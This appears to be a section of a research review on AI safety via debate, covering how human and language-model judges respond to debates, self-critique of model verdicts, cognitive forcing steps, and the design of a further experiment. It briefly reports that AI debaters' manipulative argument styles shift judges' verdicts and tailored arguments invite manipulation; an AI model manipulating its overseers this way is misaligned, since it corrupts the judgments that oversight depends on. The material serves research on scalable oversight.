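On average, people chose about one fewer opposing persona than agreeing personas. Those who chose more opponents also changed their views more (a correlation of 0.38), although open-minded people might do both. People with a strong tendency towards confirmation bias generally read less of the opposing side. This pattern seemed weaker in the debate, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the topics had an agreed answer, so the experiment couldn't have shown that anyone's judgment improved.

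Requiring judges to hear both sides doesn't fully correct their bias. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that the way one side presented its case still shifted verdicts towards that side, despite the other side's rebuttals.

The next table shows which experiments recorded judges' first answers and what judges had to do besides read. None of the experiments required judges to write reasons against their own answers.

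| Experiment | Did judges answer before the arguments? | What else they did |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Yes | Could question the AI, and justified their final verdict |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | In two of five conditions, discussed the question with people or AI models |
| Recchia and colleagues, one-turn debates | Yes | Questioned the AI |
| Recchia and colleagues, online research | Yes | Looked for evidence on the web |
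| Shi and colleagues | Yes | Chose which personas took part |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Read every speech in order |

If Mercier and Sperber are right that people defend an opinion harder once they have stated it, the experiments that recorded judges' first answers may underestimate how well debate works on judges who haven't yet given one.

### Models as judges

Debates are much cheaper to run with a language model as the judge than with a human, but the results vary greatly between models. The table shows how the same debates, from the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, changed the accuracy of five commercial models. For the last column, the researchers told the model to hold a general belief about the topic, which was true in half of the cases and false in the other half. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

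| Judge | No added belief | Added belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Three small open models lost accuracy when they had no added belief. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy, for example, fell from 72% to 48%.

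Carro and colleagues conclude that humans correct their judgments through debate but weaker models do not. Part of this difference may come from the judges' initial accuracy. The human judges were 41% accurate, so debate would help them even if right judges switched somewhat more often than wrong ones. A judge that is 85% accurate improves only if its switching rate is more than 5.7 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones. If Claude Sonnet 4 had switched at the same rates as the human judges in the COVID-19 debates (45% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones), its accuracy would have fallen from 85% to 79%, the same as its actual drop. The close match is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that a model can lose accuracy in a debate even if it weighs arguments no worse than people do.

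This can't explain the last column, where the models started near 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 still gained nothing on average, because debate had opposite effects on its two groups of verdicts.

| Belief given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91% → 93% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13% → 8% | 11% → 21% |

The consultant, who argued for each side equally often, reduced the model's reliance on whichever belief it had been given, while debate slightly increased it. The increase resembles the disputed polarisation that Lord, Ross and Lepper reported in people.

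The result could have a less psychological explanation. The debaters had to argue in line with the general beliefs, so one would argue that supersonic aircraft had never existed and the other that they had. A judge model instructed to believe the first could use the debate to identify which specific answer fitted its instructions. It would then be following its instructions more accurately rather than resisting an argument. Other models behaved differently under the same instructions. When the instructed belief was false, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after debate, while GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%.

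Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on their human judges, including each person's age, politics and views on COVID-19. When the debaters knew the persona, these judges were 78.5% accurate after debate, compared with 70.1% for the humans and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. These are final scores, so they don't show how many verdicts the debate corrected. They also don't show that the personas reproduced human bias. After a debate, the model's verdict matched that of the person it imitated 66% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o's verdict did without a persona.

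### Self-critique and an outside critic

A model can also argue against its own answer. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT the title question after its answers, and cited Lord and colleagues and the quiz experiments as precedents. One answer described the "too much choice" effect, the claim that people choose less readily and less happily when they have more options. It cited a famous jam experiment but omitted a large review that found an average effect of almost zero. When asked whether it could be wrong, ChatGPT mentioned failed replications and publication bias.

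The share of the opposing case that a judge finds alone (*g* in the earlier model) can be high for a language model because its training data contains many counterarguments. But a language model can't supply facts it doesn't have, just as the arbitrator who has never heard of the leak can't.

Hills repeated each demonstration more than ten times and got similar results from other companies' models, but he didn't measure accuracy. All of his examples began with a flawed answer, so a model that replies "yes, I could be wrong" to everything would pass these demonstrations, but it might abandon many correct answers in ordinary use.

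Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, made the comparison that is missing for human judges, or something close to it. They tested three judge models on seven biases, with 500 questions for each. The procedure has three steps:

1. The judge picks one of the answers without explaining its choice.
2. A critic receives the question, the possible answers, the judge's choice and a description of one bias. It reasons about whether that bias affected the choice.
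3. The judge reads the critique and decides again.

The critic was either the judge model itself or RBD-8B, a separate, smaller model trained to detect bias. The instructions to the judge and the critic were otherwise the same. Each cell below gives the score with no critic, then with the separate critic, then with the judge as its own critic. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the row on order, where they show how often the judge made the same choice after the two answers swapped places.

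| Bias towards | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 94.0 / 97.8 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 97.2 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 89.4 / 91.6 |
| The answer listed first | 87.4 / 82.0 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 76.2 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 60.4 / 87.8 |
| The supposed majority view | 95.4 / 96.4 / 97.4 | 88.4 / 91.4 / 92.8 | 90.2 / 92.6 / 96.2 |
| A cheerful tone | 86.4 / 87.6 / 89.8 | 86.2 / 88.2 / 89.4 | 78.9 / 82.3 / 82.5 |
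| Fake citations | 78.8 / 81.2 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 77.6 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 61.8 / 65.6 |
| Confident wording | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 91.4 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 91.6 / 96.2 |
| Polished formatting | 97.6 / 95.0 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.0 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 88.6 / 95.6 |

Self-critique did better than the separate critic in 20 of the 21 cases, by 4 points on average. It also improved on having no critic in 20 of 21, by an average of 4.6 points. The separate critic's average improvement was only half a point, mainly because it made all three judges more sensitive to the order of the answers, a bias its training had covered. (Order matters to model judges in debates too, as in the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues where the second speaker had an advantage.)

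This is good evidence that a capable model can usefully criticise its own verdict, but much weaker evidence that self-generated counterarguments work better than an opponent's. The two critics differed in ability and training as well as in whether they were the judge. Having the three judges criticise one another's verdicts would have given better evidence about the effect of an outside critic. The separate critic's task was also to look for bias whichever answer the judge had chosen, whereas an opponent would have argued for the other answer and might have brought new facts.

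Yin and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 criticises a verdict less harshly when told that the verdict is its own rather than another model's. The final scores in the two conditions never differed by more than 0.8 points on any bias. By contrast, people in the experiments by Trouche and colleagues were much stricter with their own arguments when they thought someone else had written them. The tests aren't quite alike, because the critic model saw only the judge's answer, not the reasoning behind it.

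A judge can also score well on some of the tests just by being suspicious. In the tests on citations, confident wording and formatting, the researchers always added these features to the wrong answer and made the right one plainer. For example, an answer falsely claiming that phones die if you charge them past 100% cited an invented 2021 paper. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would get a perfect score on the citation tests but do badly on real questions, where the better answer often has better sources.

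On the citation test, Claude Opus 4.6 initially got 106 questions wrong. Self-critique corrected 28 of them and made no correct verdicts wrong, which is far more selective than any human result in this section. This is probably partly because the critic's instructions required clear evidence before it could report bias. The same caution also made it miss errors. In one case, the critic correctly described a paper linking vaccines to autism as fraudulent, but still defended the judge's choice of the answer that cited it, saying that answer fit the question better.

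Warning the judge before the verdict worked better on this test. When the instructions explained that fake citations don't make an answer more correct, Claude Opus 4.6 got 62 of the 106 right, though the net gain implies that the warning also made about three correct verdicts wrong. The warning also worked better than either critic against fake citations in the other two models. Babcock and colleagues, however, had found that warning people about bias had no effect by itself.

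The critic also did better when it was given a specific description of the bias. Self-critique improved Claude Opus 4.6's scores by an average of 3.1 points across the seven tests when it had that description, and by 1.8 points when it looked for "any systematic bias". Yin and colleagues call the general version nearly as effective as the specific one, which is true for order and tone but not for length or citations. An arbitrator who considers the opposite is like the general critic, since nobody tells her that she favours landlords because a tenant once wrecked her flat.

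### Why a model may not resist an opponent as people do

Reactance comes from people's wish to make up their own minds, and source derogation often comes from their reluctance to give up a belief. Neither motive obviously applies to a language model, which has no reputation or money at stake. But models learn from human writing, so they could reproduce the behaviour without the motive. Whether they do needs to be measured in each model.

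In some settings, models give in to social pressure, which is the opposite of what reactance would predict. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate they had read. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. When it didn't, minority judges switched more often if they were right (26%) than if they were wrong (18%). In panels of different models, judges who were wrong switched more often.

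The citation tests similarly suggest that models can trust a source too much. An invented study lowered Gemma 4's accuracy to 51%, about what it would get by guessing. In the model described earlier, the judge's discount *d* would be negative here, the reverse of source derogation.

A model judge might still discount an opponent's argument if told that the opponent was arguing an assigned side, as people seem to do with a devil's advocate. These experiments don't show whether it would, because none of them gave a model the same counterargument labeled in different ways, as its own, an opponent's or a neutral critic's. The answer may also vary between models, as the effect of debate did.

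## Adding a consider-the-opposite step to a two-sided debate

A judge in a two-sided debate has already heard someone argue against the side she favors. An added consider-the-opposite step would have to correct the mistakes that remain after she hears that argument, and nobody seems to have tested whether it can.

Such mistakes are common. In a 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, 54 of the 92 people who judged a single debate began with the wrong answer. Of those 54, 19 switched to the right answer, but 35 kept the wrong one after reading the case against it. Another four switched from the right answer to the wrong one. A further step could therefore correct up to 39 wrong verdicts, but it could also overturn some of the 53 right ones.

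### What an opponent leaves uncorrected

The tenant can't answer a reason he has never heard, such as the arbitrator's memory of her own wrecked flat. The AI debaters had the same problem, because Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's beliefs but didn't show them to the debaters.

The arbitrator could tell both sides about her flat, but this would also help whichever side is wrong. The landlord's debater, for example, could compare his floor with hers in every speech. Liu and colleagues found that manipulative styles of argument shift verdicts in AI debates, and they warn that tailoring arguments to individual readers creates even more opportunity for manipulation. A consider-the-opposite step lets her question the reason without revealing it to either side.

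The step could also make her reconsider an argument she heard and dismissed. Judges in the experiment by Liu and colleagues couldn't skip a speech, because each one stayed on the screen for a minimum time. But they identified the culprit in a detective story 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and only 41% when that debater spoke second. There were only four stories, and the true side went first in two and second in the other two, so easier stories may explain part of the gap. If speaking order explains the rest, many judges read the second speaker's case without giving it enough weight.

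Most judges also missed the manipulation. After the verdict, about 30% of those who had read a manipulated debate could say which side had used the manipulative style. Those who could had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest, though some may have called a side biased because they had just decided against it. Asking about style before the verdict might help more judges notice. But the true side used these styles as often as the false side, so distrusting them would make judges harder to manipulate without making them more accurate on average.

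### How the step could fail

If the arbitrator has to give a reason against the landlord just after the tenant has finished, she will probably repeat one of the tenant's points, such as "there may have been a leak". She has already given that point whatever weight she thinks it deserves, and her version is weaker than the tenant's because it leaves out the email he sent in March. She may reject the point a second time and feel that she has now been especially fair.

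Asking the judge only for reasons that nobody has mentioned would prevent this repetition, but it would make the task harder because the tenant has already used the best objections. Judges who struggle to fill a long list can become more confident in their first view, and after a good debate even a short list may be hard to fill.

The nearest evidence comes from the judges who read a debate and then discussed it with other people. Of 127 judges, six switched to the right answer during the discussion and seven switched away from it. Among those who had started the experiment with a false general belief about the topic, accuracy stayed at 48% while average confidence rose from 63 to 68 out of 100. This suggests that further thought after a debate can raise confidence without improving accuracy.

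Adding this step may also undo some of the debate's corrections. Of the 53 judges who were right after the single debate, 19 had held the wrong answer a few minutes earlier. Telling these 19 to consider the opposite of their current verdict would make them argue for the view they had just abandoned. They already know the reasons for that view, so they may find this easy and switch back.

### The break-even sum

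The earlier formula for the change in accuracy, (1 − *p*)*c* − *ph*, also applies to the added step. Here *p* is the share of verdicts that are right after the debate, *c* is the share of wrong verdicts that the step corrects, and *h* is the share of right ones that it spoils. When *p* is 57.6%, the change is 0.424*c* − 0.576*h*, so accuracy improves only if *c* is more than about 1.36 times *h*. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical step that corrects 20% of wrong verdicts and spoils 5% of right ones.

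| Verdicts already right (*p*) | *c* must exceed *h* by a factor of | *c* needed if *h* is 5% | Gain if *c* is 20% and *h* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 5% | +7.5 points |
| 57.6% | 1.36 | 6.8% | +5.6 points |
| 70% | 2.33 | 11.7% | +2.5 points |
| 80% | 4.00 | 20% | 0 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 45% | −2.5 points |
| 95% | 19.00 | 95% | −3.8 points |

Considering the opposite helps judges who are often wrong but harms those who are usually right, so it could easily make a strong model such as GPT-5.2 a worse judge even if it helped human judges.

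The group discussions corrected 13% of wrong verdicts (6 of 47) and reversed 9% of right ones (7 of 80), so the correction rate was 1.46 times the rate of new errors. That ratio would have raised accuracy among judges who started at 57.6%, but these judges started at 63% and needed a ratio above 1.70. When people instead exchanged messages with two AI models after the debate, 9 of 48 wrong verdicts became right and 6 of 57 right ones became wrong. That ratio was 1.8, and anything above 1.2 would have raised accuracy. Either result could reverse if a few judges had decided differently.

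Using the step only on doubtful verdicts could improve the odds that it helps. Carro and colleagues pooled the judges who read single debates with those who went on to a discussion, and found that 61.3% were right after the debate. Among the 27.6% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, which leaves about 56% right among the others. The step would need a ratio of *c* to *h* of 3 for the confident judges, but only about 1.3 for everyone else. However, judges who are unsure of a right answer are presumably also the easiest to talk out of it, so *h* may rise along with *c*.

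### Lessons from people who check AI advice

Researchers have tested similar steps on people who use AI advice. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they can accept an AI's recommendation, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such features reduced overreliance on the AI more than explaining its recommendations did. People tended to do better with the systems they liked less, and those high in need for cognition, who enjoy thinking hard, benefited most.

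Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would be violent. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition. The paper also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. The arbitrator may also benefit more from an objection she can check in the file, such as the missing dates on the photographs, than from one she can only think about.

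The most encouraging recent result comes from *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), a study in a university data science course. Each student wrote a short proposal and then received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Four suggestions were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references or an irrelevant data source. Some students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to justify each decision in writing. The comparison covers 129 students.

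Students who wrote justifications accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones, compared with 65% and 81% among students who didn't. With equal numbers of flawed and sound suggestions, the justification group would decide correctly 72.5% of the time, compared with 58% for the other group. Writing justifications reduced wrong acceptances with no sign of increasing wrong rejections, so a step with these effects would easily pass the break-even test.

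However, nobody had argued against the flawed suggestions before the students had to justify accepting them. In a debate, an opponent would already have pointed out that the references were fictitious, and the students who still accepted the suggestion would be the hardest to correct. Many of the justifications were also superficial. The requirement may have worked mainly by making students slow down, which debate judges have to do anyway if they read every speech.

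### Where to put the step

Putting the step before the debate matches cognitive forcing most closely. The arbitrator would read the file, write down her leaning and argue against it before either side spoke. Her private reasons should be easiest to notice then, because the debaters haven't yet given her more respectable ones. But she doesn't know about the leak, so her objections will be poor. Mercier and Sperber would also expect her to defend her leaning harder once she has stated it.

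O'Brien's experiments on police files support placing the step between speeches, because the students who questioned their own view did so halfway through the file. In a debate, though, a step after the opening speech affects only the side that spoke first. Suppose the landlord's and tenant's speeches are equally strong, and the step takes 2 points off whichever comes first. Whoever speaks second then wins by 2 points, so the step has created an order effect. Repeating it after every speech would be fairer but slower.

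If the step comes just before the verdict, the arbitrator has heard both sides in full, and she argues against her own leaning whichever side it favours. This is also when she is most likely to repeat the tenant's arguments, because they are fresh in her mind. A compromise is to have her write down her leaning and all her reasons for it before the debate, then look for weaknesses in those reasons after the last speech. She would record her private reasons early and question them once she has heard the facts.

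Designers can also make the step conditional. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on AI support, describes a consider-the-opposite prompt that appears only when the AI finds something abnormal in an image of the eye and the doctor doesn't. Such a prompt can only lead the doctor to add a diagnosis, which may suit medicine, where missing a disease can be worse than a false alarm. But an arbitrator who had to reconsider only her rulings for landlords would become biased towards tenants.

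### What to ask

The wording determines which mistakes a judge is likely to find. The table gives three versions and an answer the arbitrator might write after the debate.

| Question | Possible answer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| What is the weakest part of your own reasoning? | "I keep thinking of the tenant who wrecked my flat." | She doesn't notice the reason that matters |
| What is the best case for the other side? | "There was a leak, and he reported it in March." | She repeats the tenant's speech |
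| Would you trust this evidence as much if it had pointed the other way? | "I ignored his plumber because he paid him, but the landlord paid for the repair estimate." | She corrects a double standard but finds no new facts |

The best case for the other side is the least useful of these after a debate, because the opponent has just presented it. Disputants also gained from listing weaknesses in their own case, but apparently not from writing up their opponent's view. The question about evidence pointing the other way doesn't require the judge to invent anything. It targets biased assimilation, and a judge who already treats both sides' evidence alike can answer yes and move on, so it should change few correct verdicts.

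Some experimental evidence on wording comes from a different task. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plan and draft for each of five writing jobs. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify what the AI had assumed in a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed.

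People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed reliably from the group that clicked a button. Doing both exercises did not clearly help. Participants nevertheless found the what-if question more helpful, so judges' opinions of a step may be a poor guide to whether it works.

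Looking for assumptions resembles looking for weaknesses in one's own reasoning, but this is only weak evidence for that wording. The assumptions group could choose from suggested answers written by GPT-4o, while the what-if group got a standard template, so the suggested answers may have mattered more than the question. Ghosh and colleagues also report a second analysis, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, in which the assumptions group was the *least* accurate. In that analysis, the tasks with planted errors appear easier than the others, but in the raw scores they appear harder. The outcome may be coded backwards in the adjusted analysis, but until someone checks, the ranking of the wordings is uncertain.

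An AI system could ask the questions instead. A neutral questioner might ask the arbitrator, "Apart from the speeches, what makes you believe the landlord?" and bring out a reason she would not have thought to list. *Critical Inker* (2026), which describes a Socratic writing tool, cites earlier research in which people judged logic more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions. In *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems* (2026), one AI agent repeatedly questioned another's explanations of physics experiments, and scores for consistency, completeness and calibration rose over seven rounds. Such questioning may help model judges, but these agents were improving an explanation, with no opponent and no verdict to overturn. There is reason for caution with human judges, because the questions that GPT-4 wrote for Recchia and colleagues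 had no overall benefit.

It is also hard to separate a questioner from an opponent. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes an assistant that asks students for evidence and raises counterarguments they have missed, but refuses to make the decision for them. The missed counterarguments come from the AI, so any benefit from them isn't evidence for self-generation. If the AI questions only the judges it rates as wrong, they can infer that rating from being questioned, so it would have to question everyone in the same way.

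### The missing experiment

To find out whether the step works, an experimenter could have people read a debate between two AI systems, give a provisional verdict and confidence rating, and then do one of four things:

1. Give their final verdict immediately.
2. Spend five minutes summarising both sides, then give a final verdict.
3. Spend five minutes on the consider-the-opposite step, then give a final verdict.
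4. Spend five minutes reading what someone in the third group wrote, then give a final verdict.

The experiment includes a summary group because any pause might help. For the same reason, *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), which proposes a reflection step for scientists who use AI, recommends comparing that step with a matched delay and a generic checklist. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. That would make a good checklist if the experimenter can add another group.

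The last group makes this a yoked design. Each reader must have read the same debate as the writer and reached the same provisional verdict, or the writer's objections would support the reader's view instead of challenging it. The experimenter should also tell readers that the writers had to object to their own verdicts, because readers might otherwise take the objections as a sign that another judge disagreed with them.

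| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Summarising helps as much as the step | Judges needed a second look, and the counterarguments added nothing |
| Writing and reading help equally, and more than summarising | The content of the objections matters, and producing them doesn't |
| Writing helps more than reading | Judges persuade themselves, or their objections fit their own private reasons |
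| Reading helps more than writing | Judges examine objections more carefully when someone else wrote them |

Impartial readers should also mark which objections repeat the debate and which are new. If nearly all are repeats and the step still helps, it works by making the judge reconsider arguments they had dismissed. A fifth group could hear one more speech from the debater who opposes their provisional verdict. Comparing this group with the third would show whether judges benefit more from five minutes of an opponent's speech or from five minutes spent on their own objections.

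The experiment has to be large. Suppose the step raises accuracy from 57.6% to 62.6%, slightly less than the imaginary step in the earlier table would. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judges needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [0.576 × 0.424 + 0.626 × 0.374] / (0.626 − 0.576)²

which is 7.85 × 0.478 / 0.0025, or about 1,500. Four groups would need 6,000 people. With 92 judges in each group, the number who read a single debate for Carro and colleagues, an experimenter would have the same chance of detecting only a difference of about 20 points. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes, and at that rate 6,000 judges would cost $27,000 before bonuses, fees and the extra time for writing.

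The provisional verdicts could reduce the number of judges needed. Suppose the step moves 8% of all judges from a wrong verdict to a right one and 3% from right to wrong, while the summary moves 3% each way. Comparing the groups' changes in verdict, rather than only their final verdicts, would then take about 530 judges per group. But giving a provisional verdict may make judges less willing to change it, so some judges should skip it to test for this effect. The experimenter also needs many different debates, because thousands of judges reading the same four stories would mostly show how the step works on those four.

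For questions of value, the experimenter should measure the order effect instead by showing the two halves of each group the same speeches in opposite orders. Suppose 60% of judges choose side A when it speaks first and 40% when it speaks second. If the step reduces this gap from 20 points to 10, about 1,500 judges per group would again give an 80% chance of detecting the change.

A smaller gap could also mean that the step made judges more erratic. If a quarter of them switched sides at random, 60% and 40% would become 55% and 45%, which also halves the gap. To tell the difference, the experimenter should also vary a fact that ought to matter, such as whether the tenant reported the leak. Random switching would halve the influence of that fact too, while a step that corrects bias should reduce the influence of speaking order and leave the influence of the tenant's report about the same.
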